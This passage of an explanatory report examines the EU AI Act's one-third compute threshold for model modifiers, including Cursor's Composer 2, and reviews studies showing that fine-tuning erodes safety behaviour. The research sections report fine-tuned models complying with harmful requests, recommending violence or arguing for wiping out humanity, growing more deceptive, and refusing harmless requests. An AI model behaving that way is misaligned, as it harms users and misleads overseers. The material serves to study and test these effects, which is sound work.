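If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the base model and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead compares the modifier's compute with a third of the threshold for the base model's tier. This is a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a systemic-risk model.

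In the example, the base developer published both P and D, so the fallback doesn't apply. Had it withheld the token count, the threshold would have dropped from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², which is 63 times lower. The fine-tuner would still not have become a provider, because its compute was about 40 times below even the lower threshold. But a company that trained the same model on 100 billion tokens of legal text would become a provider under the fallback, although its compute was only 2% of the 2.1 × 10²⁴ threshold.

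Both fallbacks are strict, because each is about the lowest value the true threshold could normally have. Training an ordinary-tier model usually takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so a third of that compute is at least 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. The gap between the fallbacks is odd, though, because someone modifying a systemic-risk model of unknown size can use 100 times as much compute before reaching the threshold as someone modifying an ordinary model of unknown size.

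Modifiers may not be able to demand the base model's training compute figure. In its questions and answers, the Commission lists computational resources among the contents of the file that a provider keeps for the authorities. Its list for companies building on the model covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but not compute. A base developer can therefore withhold the figure and leave its modifiers with the stricter test. In practice this will mostly affect open-weight models whose developers don't disclose the number of training tokens, even though anyone can count the parameters from the weights.

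### Why the threshold is relative

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, initially proposed a fixed threshold in April 2025. Under its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, anyone who used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have become its provider. A modification of the 70-billion-parameter model would have crossed that threshold at about 7 billion training tokens, compared with 5 trillion under the final rule. The medical fine-tune would have reached more than a quarter of the draft threshold.

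The change was made because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. Training on 2 billion tokens takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP with 70 billion parameters and a tenth of that with 7 billion. A company modifying the larger model could therefore cross a fixed threshold when a company making the same kind of change to the smaller model, with the same data, would not. A relative threshold treats them alike. The Commission adds that this should not discourage people from modifying small models, because although their threshold is lower, each modification also takes less compute.

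This argument covers the number of parameters but not the amount of original training data. If one 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and another on 15 trillion, a modifier may add about 670 billion tokens to the first and 5 trillion to the second. The Commission doesn't explain why the allowed modification should be more than seven times as large for the model trained on more data.

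The rule is very permissive for the largest models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a modification threshold of one third of that, about 1.7 × 10²⁶. Another company could use sixteen times the systemic-risk threshold to modify the model and still stay below this limit. Under the draft, that company would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission also gives reasons for placing duties on modifiers above the threshold. Authorities and companies further down the chain may need to know how the model's properties have changed. A modification that large has probably used a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. And for a systemic-risk model, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risk. The last reason implies that the original provider's risk assessment should cover smaller changes.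 This works only if the original provider did a risk assessment, which the Act did not require for the base model in the example.

### What a new provider has to do

Suppose the fine-tuner had used 6 trillion tokens and crossed the threshold. Its duties would be limited to the modification. It would have to document what it changed and which data it added, and have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary for the new data only. If it were based outside the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there. It could add its documentation to the base developer's. An open-source release might exempt it from some of these duties. None of them would require it to test whether the modified model is safe to give medical answers.

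A company takes on many more duties if it modifies a systemic-risk model past the threshold. The Commission presumes that the modified model has the same high-impact capabilities as the original, so the company must notify the Commission and then meet all the duties for providers of systemic-risk models. This part of the guidelines does not limit those duties to "the modification only". The April draft would have expressly required the company to redo the risk assessment for the whole modified model, using whatever it could learn about the original.

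The modifier can contest the classification by presenting evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of managing the risk. The modifier's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

### Chains, merges and distilled models

The guidelines describe one original provider and one modifier, but open-weight models often pass through longer chains. Suppose three companies in turn modify the example's base model, each using 30% of the compute that has gone into the model so far:

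| Company | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| First modifier | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Second modifier | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Third modifier | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.38 × 10²⁵ |

The Commission hasn't said whether "the original model" means the model each company started from or the first base model. If it means the model each company started from, no company uses a third of that model's compute, even though the final model contains more than twice the first base model's compute and the second modifier has already taken the total past 10²⁵ FLOP. If it means the first base model, the second modifier is at 39% and becomes a provider. It could avoid that by using 1.89 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the first modifier, and the total would still be just over 10²⁵ FLOP.

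A single modifier can produce the same result if the base model is large enough. For any base between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, adding less than a third of the base's compute can lift the total above 10²⁵. Annex A.1 counts the compute behind pre-existing weights towards a model's cumulative total, so the Act would presume the modified model to be a systemic-risk model, even though the modifier fell below the one-third indicator that section 3.2 uses to identify a new provider. Under the April draft, a modifier that knew or should have known the base model's compute had to add its own, and took on the systemic-risk duties if the sum exceeded 10²⁵. Section 3.2 of the final guidelines omits that rule. The Commission could still argue that such a modification significantly changes systemic risk, because one third is only an indicator.

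Merging two models by averaging their weights takes almost no compute, so a company that merges two derivatives stays far below the one-third threshold. But the annex counts the compute used to train all the combined weights toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Suppose someone merges the medical model with a legal model made from the same base. Counting the shared base once gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting it twice gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, enough for the merged model to be presumed to pose systemic risk. Counting it once is surely the sensible reading, since its developer trained it only once, but the annex doesn't address merged models that share a base.

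A distilled student model has new weights, so its maker is an ordinary developer and the one-third test doesn't apply. The compute that trained the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. If a company distilled the 70-billion-parameter model into a student with 8 billion parameters, using 3 trillion tokens, training would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is above the threshold for a general-purpose model, so the company would be the provider of the whole student and would have to document all of it. Fine-tuning the teacher with the same compute would probably produce a more capable model, but it would use only 7% of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold and so would bring no provider duties.

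A provider that released a general-purpose model before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the lifecycle rule extends this deadline to later versions of the same model. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a third party that significantly changes such a model after August 2025 does not seem to share the grace period and must comply for its modification. For up to two years, the Act may therefore require documentation of the modification but not of the original model.

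### Composer 2, a modification larger than its base

When the Commission wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to meet the one-third criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later, in March 2026, the AI coding company Cursor released Composer 2, a model that easily met the criterion by the company's account. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) recounts how users spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor then confirmed it was the base. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. If that is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the original model's, or about nine times the threshold.

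The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share for this version at 85%, between five and six times the base model's share.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms a lot of further training, first on a large dataset of mostly code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It gives no FLOP totals, but a rough estimate is possible. Kimi K2.5 has a mixture-of-experts design, so only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active for any one token. The 6 × P × D shortcut is for dense models, so here P has to be the number of active parameters. Using all 1.04 trillion would overstate the compute by a factor of about 32.

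Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, reports 15.5 trillion training tokens for the earlier Kimi K2, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Another blog, Build Fast with AI, reports that the rest of Cursor's chart for Composer 2.5 is 7.5% each for Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. If the further training that turned K2 into K2.5 used as much compute as training K2, the base model took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

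| Model | Base (FLOP) | Cursor's training (FLOP) | Multiple of the one-third threshold | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 17 | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The absolute figures could easily be off by a factor of two. The multiples in the fourth column depend only on Cursor's percentages, which the company published when it had a reason to stress its contribution.

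It isn't clear how much of the compute used in reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold. Much of it usually goes into practice attempts, in which the model works through tasks before the training program adjusts the weights. For ordinary models, Annex A.1 counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which may not include these attempts. But Cursor's compute for Composer 2 would pass the threshold even if only a ninth of it counted.

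The answers to the other questions in section 3.2 support the same conclusion. Moonshot said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor says it ran the training itself and sent each new set of weights to Fireworks, which ran the practice attempts. Cursor therefore seems to have controlled the weights, and it made the model for its own product.

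The capabilities changed too, though unevenly. The score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's internal test of programming tasks and from 47.3 to 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's software, but Moonshot reported 73.0 for it. Even a modification with three times the original compute may barely change the scores on some benchmarks.

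Cursor is therefore very likely the provider of the modified model under the guidelines if it offers Composer 2 in the EU. Cursor has less room under the final guidelines than under the April draft to argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. The draft included the example of a model trained only on code, whose maker could argue that its abilities were too narrow. The Commission dropped that example and added a note that "text" includes code. Composer 2 also began as a general model, and it writes plans and answers questions in addition to writing code.

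The larger issue is whether Composer 2 is a systemic-risk model. By the estimate above, Kimi K2.5 is below 10²⁵ FLOP and Composer 2 is above it. Even if the base took only half the estimated compute, Composer 2's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Robinson's ratio is right. Section 3.2.2 covers only modifications of models already in the systemic-risk tier, but Cursor would be a provider in its own right, and its model's cumulative compute, including the base, would exceed the Act's threshold. Cursor could contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that Composer 2 does not match the most advanced models, but that would be harder because its own report calls the model's accuracy "competitive with the strongest frontier models".

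Cursor may soon be a simpler case. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Cursor has told the US Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese base models, and it is already training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Whoever places that model on the EU market will be the provider of the whole model, so the one-third rule will not apply.

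### Whether the rule changed in 2026

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI are dated 18 July 2025, but lawyers' summaries from 2026 can give the impression that it issued new ones that year. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. The first date probably has the wrong year, and the second may come from the web page about the guidelines. Mayer Brown's description, including the threshold of 10²³ FLOP and the compliance dates, matches the 2025 text.

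In April 2026, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page still pointed to the same guidelines and timetable, and the Commission's questions and answers still gave the one-third rule.

The AI Office published more answers in 2026. CADE's summary, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, describes a section on modified models, under which obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. The emphasis on control fits the footnote about who holds the weights. The summary reports no new threshold, so the one-third rule appears to stand as the Commission wrote it in 2025, though the Commission has said it may revise its approach as technology and the market change.

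### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, notes that the "simple request for information" was more complex than its name suggests. Mätzler infers that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or systemic-risk models and to have their documentation ready. According to *The AI Act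 questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026), the questions covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer further questions about their additional duties.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office, in its 2026 answers, described "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool, with formal powers to be used if those fail. An inaccurate answer to a formal request can itself lead to a fine. The firm advises providers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to record their reasoning.

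For the fine-tuner in the example, that record could be half a page stating where the base model came from, who holds the modified weights, and how the fine-tuner calculated that its training compute was 2,500 times below the threshold. A company near the one-third threshold would need much more, including the source of the base model's compute figure and the margin of error in both estimates. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models, so a modifier's customers may raise questions about its model directly with the Office.

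## Testing whether safety results survive fine-tuning

The fine-tuner in the example is far from becoming a provider under the AI Act, but its medical model may still behave quite differently from the base. Suppose the base developer had voluntarily tested its model and found that it refused 95% of harmful requests. The agent builder would want to know whether that figure holds after training on 2 billion tokens of medical text. In published experiments, safety results often get worse after fine-tuning, even when the training data is harmless. The drop varies so much between models, datasets and repeated runs that nobody can predict it for a given derivative without testing that derivative.

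### Safety after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were among the first to measure how fine-tuning affects safety. They collected 330 harmful requests across 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, 31.8% of the model's answers received the worst rating. The unmodified model's rate was 1.8% in another part of the study, but that test used different standing instructions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Adding 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data lowered the rate to 20–22%, still worse than the original model.

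Two years later, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment many times to see how stable the effect was (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset, using 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each. Each run went through the data five times, and they repeated every run with five random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then counted how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark each resulting model fulfilled.

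Both models became substantially more compliant after fine-tuning on each dataset. Further passes through the data either increased compliance again or left it at the higher level. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the models had less safety training to lose.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became safer on average when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca through OpenAI's own interface, again with five seeds, though the scores varied widely. However, when the tuned models did answer a request for hate speech, some of their answers were more abusive than anything the original had produced. According to the interface's log, OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, and the team suspects that OpenAI adds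 other safeguards too. The results therefore provide little evidence of what the same training would do to downloaded weights.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe in a language that the fine-tuner doesn't retest. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. One run took about 78 minutes on a laptop. They then gave the model 291 harmful requests in each language and used an automatic safety classifier to label the answers. Averaged over three seeds, the share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. The researchers detected no change in English, so a company that retested the model only in English would have missed the increase. The Korean rate rose just as much when they left the Korean examples out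 of the training data.

### Derivatives that people have published

Laboratory fine-tunes on Alpaca may not resemble the models developers publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested published derivatives instead. From about 2,700 derivatives of four popular small models on Hugging Face, they selected about 1,300 by keyword. They used a language model to score how well each one's documentation covered its task, training method, data and safety. They then read the best-documented entries, chose a varied set, and kept the Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B families for the main study. They also tested four derivatives each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The sample over-represents well-documented models and includes some whose makers deliberately weakened refusals, so its averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole.

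The table shows the average change from the instruction-tuned original, in percentage points. A minus sign always means worse.

| Derivatives of | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (7 models) | −3.1 | −0.6 | +2.4 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
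| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

Han and Takahashi report larger losses for the first row, 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse. Their average includes the pretrained Llama, which came before the instruction-tuned version and so can't show how fine-tuning changed that version. With the pretrained model excluded, a single derivative accounts for most of the remaining loss on harmful requests.

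Individual models varied widely around the averages. A coding model derived from Qwen3-1.7B lost 13 points on harmful requests and 16 on cyber misuse. Another model derived from Qwen3-1.7B, trained to call software functions, gained 18 points on harmful requests, but its score for accepting harmless ones fell by 30, so much of its apparent safety may come from refusing more requests of every kind. Documentation was a poor predictor of these changes, since models whose makers had written about safety ranged from nearly unchanged to much worse.

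### Emergent misalignment

The models in these experiments were mostly responding to harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also make a model suggest harmful ideas that nobody asked for. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes recommended violence to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. In this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task causes misaligned behaviour in areas the training did not cover. According to a follow-up paper, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as teaching material.

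The original figures probably overstate how common the behaviour is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each open model on a single pass through 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds tried. Three others showed a significant difference with only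 one seed. After training on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test, though the test covers harm and safety, which overlaps with what the models learned from the advice.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its bad behaviour increased after fine-tuning. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, once each, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside each dataset's subject. Their score is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so a model that goes from 10% to 37% scores 0.3. The average score was 0.57 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and practically zero for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen score may be low because the model's unusual design left much of the network out of reach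 of the adapters used for fine-tuning.

The two studies disagree less than it seems. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion parameters, and most of their datasets taught something other than insecure code. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero for misalignment on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which fits the finding that it rarely misaligns smaller models. Other training data can have a much stronger effect on models of the same size. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

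Other evidence suggests that the effect is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models by Dickson (2025) in which the misalignment rate stayed well under 1%, though this was about ten times the rate in the unmodified models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the spread was limited, with models misbehaving more on prompts that resembled their training data. It measured this resemblance using the base model's internal activity.

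For the medical fine-tuner, the quality of the data probably matters most. Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment, so sound medical text should carry little risk of this effect. But no one can read all 2 billion tokens, so the fine-tuner can't be sure that all of the text is sound.

### Why so little training is enough

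These experiments used very little compute. The table gives generous estimates, which count adapter training as full fine-tuning and assume 500 tokens per example for the last two rows. The last column compares each run with 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is roughly the lowest value the one-third threshold normally takes.

| Run | Tokens | FLOP | Times below 3.3 × 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, 1,800 examples, three passes | 5.5 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 300,000 |
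| Mistral-7B, 14,624 examples, five passes | 37 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 20,000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 5,400 examples, one pass | 2.7 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 30,000 |

The last run, from Schreiber and Goldstein, produced significant misalignment with one of its two seeds. Its model is also the closest in size to the example's. The example's one-third threshold is nearly two million times the compute used in the run, and the medical fine-tune used about 740 times as much compute as the run. An assessor therefore cannot use the one-third threshold to tell whether a safety result has survived.

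The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to whether safety results still hold, because changing whether a model refuses takes much less training than teaching it knowledge and skills. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens to build those into the weights. A model that refuses a request it could fulfil can already produce either response, and a small change to the weights can change which one it gives. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model while leaving more than 99% of its answers coherent.

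However, a change to the weights reduces safety only if it goes in a particular direction. Nikkumbh and colleagues altered Tiny Aya's weights at random, by as much as their fine-tuning had, and detected no rise in unsafe Korean answers. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, and it lost far less safety than it did with the human-written answers. Most of the loss seems to come from new content or a new style in the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations, neither of which is settled: the model forgets its safety training as it learns, or training it to be helpful works against its training to refuse.

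People can also remove a model's safeguards deliberately and cheaply, sometimes in ways that standard tests miss.

### Refusing less and being able to do more

A base model's safety results can rest on what it is willing to do or what it is able to do. For example, a test might find that the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, which is a result about willingness, or that it can't give working instructions even when it tries, which is a result about capability. Nearly all the experiments above measured willingness, many of them only through refusals.

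Refusals are a rough measure of harm. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a user asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The tuned Llama model replied with a mild remark about the economy and the tuned Mistral model replied with a list of abuse, but the benchmark scored both as fulfilling the request. Tiny Aya's refusal rate for harmful requests in English fell by 5.3 points after fine-tuning, without a detectable rise in answers the guard classified as unsafe.

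A refusal test can miss serious changes too. Across the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate fell by only 4 points on average and its ability scores by less than 2, while its misalignment score rose by 0.31. The most common change was an increase in deception, which a list of forbidden requests is unlikely to reveal. A single misalignment score also often hides differences in behaviour. Among pairs of models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

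None of these studies shows that fine-tuning made a model more capable of causing a catastrophe. General ability fell in every family that Han and Takahashi tested. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least. This is only mildly reassuring, because the judges assessed what the answers said and nobody checked whether the instructions would work. The training data also contained little useful information about these subjects.

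The real medical version of Apertus, by contrast, gained 9 points on medical exam questions, so a finding that the base model knows too little biology to be dangerous would need retesting even if the derivative refused just as often. The original finding may also have been unsound. If the base model refused some questions in a capability test, its low score partly reflected those refusals, and a derivative that refuses less may reveal knowledge the base model already had.

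### Telling change from noise

In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, results varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through the Dolly dataset. Across five runs, it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. That range implies a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so two teams that each trained one such model with the same recipe could get results ten points apart by chance alone.

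A single finished model's answers also vary from test to test, unless the tester sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. One of the tuned Llama models responded to a request for racist abuse with a reprimand on one attempt and with the abuse on another. Fraser and colleagues found that scores generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals, so a tester needs more samples after fine-tuning.

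The automatic judge also makes errors, and these can change when the model changes. Nikkumbh and colleagues asked three native Korean speakers from outside the team to read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found that Tiny Aya had become less safe, but they recorded rises in unsafe answers of 6 to 10 points, compared with 14 for the guard model used as the judge. An author who also read the answers blind found no significant rise. The guard's flag rate on answers to harmless Korean questions was also 5.5 points higher for the tuned model, perhaps because a change in style affected its judgments. Han and Takahashi, who used a majority vote of three automatic judges, found similar mistakes. The judges marked as successful misuse one answer that began with an apology and a refusal, and another that began with a string of punctuation marks.

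The simplest protection against sampling noise is to give both models the same prompts and look only at those where the verdict changed. Suppose, out of 300 harmful requests, the derivative answers 20 unsafely that the base handled safely, and 6 change in the other direction. If fine-tuning had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. For a split of 10 to 4, the probability would be 18%, so that split would be only weak evidence of a difference. This method is McNemar's test, which Nikkumbh and colleagues used for each language and seed.

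The same reasoning shows how many prompts a test needs. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Rise in unsafe answers | Share of verdicts that change | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | about 115 |
| 5 points | 10% | about 310 |
| 2 points | 6% | about 1,170 |

Many published benchmarks have 300 to 450 prompts, which is enough to detect a five-point rise in the failure rate but not a two-point rise. A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare and serious failures, because a model that passes all 300 prompts could still fail on 1% of similar ones.

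### A retest procedure

The experiments suggest the following steps for the fine-tuner in the example:

1. Before testing, list the base model's results that the new product relies on, and decide how much worse each may get.
2. Test the base and the derivative side by side, with the same prompts, settings and judge. A published score for the base isn't good enough, because a different judge or temperature could account for the whole difference.
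3. Run harmful requests, including medical ones, in every language the product will serve.
4. Run harmless requests through the same judge. They show whether the derivative now refuses too much and whether the judge reacts to its style.
5. Ask open questions with no harmful request in them, and test for deception. Include some prompts written in the format of the training data, because misalignment can stay hidden until a prompt resembles it.
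6. Retest general ability and instruction-following, along with any dangerous capability that the new data might have improved.
7. Ask people who speak the language to read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include the prompts where the judge's verdict changed.

The number of training seeds needed depends on what the fine-tuner wants to show. If it will release one finished model, it should test that model thoroughly and needn't train others. Sampling five answers per prompt, at the temperature customers will use, would match the number of repeats Fraser and colleagues ran. The tester should average the five before comparing models, because five answers to one prompt give less information than one answer to each of five prompts. If the fine-tuner wants to claim that its training recipe is safe, perhaps because it plans to retrain every month, it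 should train with at least three seeds and preferably five. Two were too few for Schreiber and Goldstein, whose seeds gave conflicting results for three of their 12 models.

The derivative should pass only if the test shows that any worsening is within the limit set in step 1. Finding no difference isn't enough, since a small test will usually miss one. In the Tiny Aya results, with a limit of five points, English passes because the 95% interval for its change ran from −1.8 to +3.8 points. Chinese doesn't pass without more testing, because its interval of +1.1 to +7.7 includes rises both under and over five points. Korean fails because its whole interval, +8.9 to +16.7, is above the limit. A retest that covers eight behaviours in four languages makes 32 such comparisons and will produce one or two false alarms by chance, so the tester should repeat any surprising result with new prompts.

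A derivative that fails may be repairable. Nikkumbh and colleagues added 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals to the training data, with five copies of each, and the flagged share of Korean answers dropped to about 6%, close to the original level. The model also refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6%. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. Using an earlier copy didn't work for reckless medical advice, where the harm was too close to the task itself. Any repaired model is a new derivative and needs the same tests again.

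The procedure takes little compute. One full evaluation of Tiny Aya involved 2,463 requests and about 1.4 million tokens. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, the same evaluation of the 70-billion-parameter medical model would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 1/4,000 of the compute used to fine-tune it. Generating five answers per prompt would raise that to about 1/850. Human readers will cost much more than the hardware.

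The fine-tuner can't substitute published results for its own tests. The open models in the harmless-data experiments had 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest published derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested had 27 billion. The smallest original model in their study scored only 17 out of 100 on general ability, which leaves little room to measure a loss. The longest training run in the compute table used about 37 million tokens, roughly a fiftieth of the number used in the medical fine-tune. A larger model might keep more of its safety training, or the much longer training might remove more of it.

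## Deciding when an earlier assessment may be reused after a change

Repeating every test on every derivative would waste effort, because some evidence about a base model stays true whatever a later company does to the model. For example, fine-tuning can't change which texts the base developer trained on. Engineers in older industries decide what to keep with a change impact analysis, a documented study of which earlier safety evidence a change has invalidated. They list what changed, trace what depended on it, and repeat the tests and analyses the change could have affected.

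### Components designed for reuse

A company that makes chips for braking systems often doesn't know which cars will use them, so it can't complete the safety argument alone. ISO 26262 therefore lets it develop a chip as a "safety element out of context", which means assuming safety requirements that a future car might place on the chip and developing the chip to meet them. The company also publishes its assumptions of use, which are the conditions under which its evidence holds. For example, it might assume that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding for ten milliseconds.

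The car maker then checks each assumption against the real car. If the car has no restart circuit, the engineers carry out an impact analysis. They may add the circuit, show that the car is safe without it, or ask for a modified chip. Until they have done so, they can't rely on any of the supplier's evidence that depends on the circuit being there.

Aviation has a more formal scheme. Until 2004, US suppliers had no set procedure for transferring accepted safety evidence from one company's project to another's. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), an advisory circular, introduced one for software such as operating systems and code libraries, and the FAA still lists it as active. For each objective in DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, the supplier states how much credit it seeks (full, partial or none), what it assumes about the later user, which documents prove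 its claim, and what work remains for the company that installs the component.

Full credit for an objective means that the installing company has nothing left to do. Otherwise the credit is partial, even if the supplier has spelled out every remaining step. A supplier might assume that everyone will use the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) with the same settings. If an assumption like this turns out to be false, the credit for that objective is lost.

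The FAA accepts a component only as part of a real project. It writes an acceptance letter after certifying a product that contains the component, and the letter has to stress that acceptance in one project is not approval in another. What happens next depends on what the later user does:

| Later situation | Effect on the earlier acceptance |
|---|---|
| Same component, limits respected, no new safety concern | The FAA need not review the component's data again |
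| Different compiler or settings, contrary to an assumption | No credit for the objectives that relied on it |
| Different processor or memory | The installer has to repeat part of the verification |
| Any change to the component itself | The letter no longer applies; impact analysis and new acceptance |
| FAA safety order on any product that contains it | The component may lose its reusable status everywhere |

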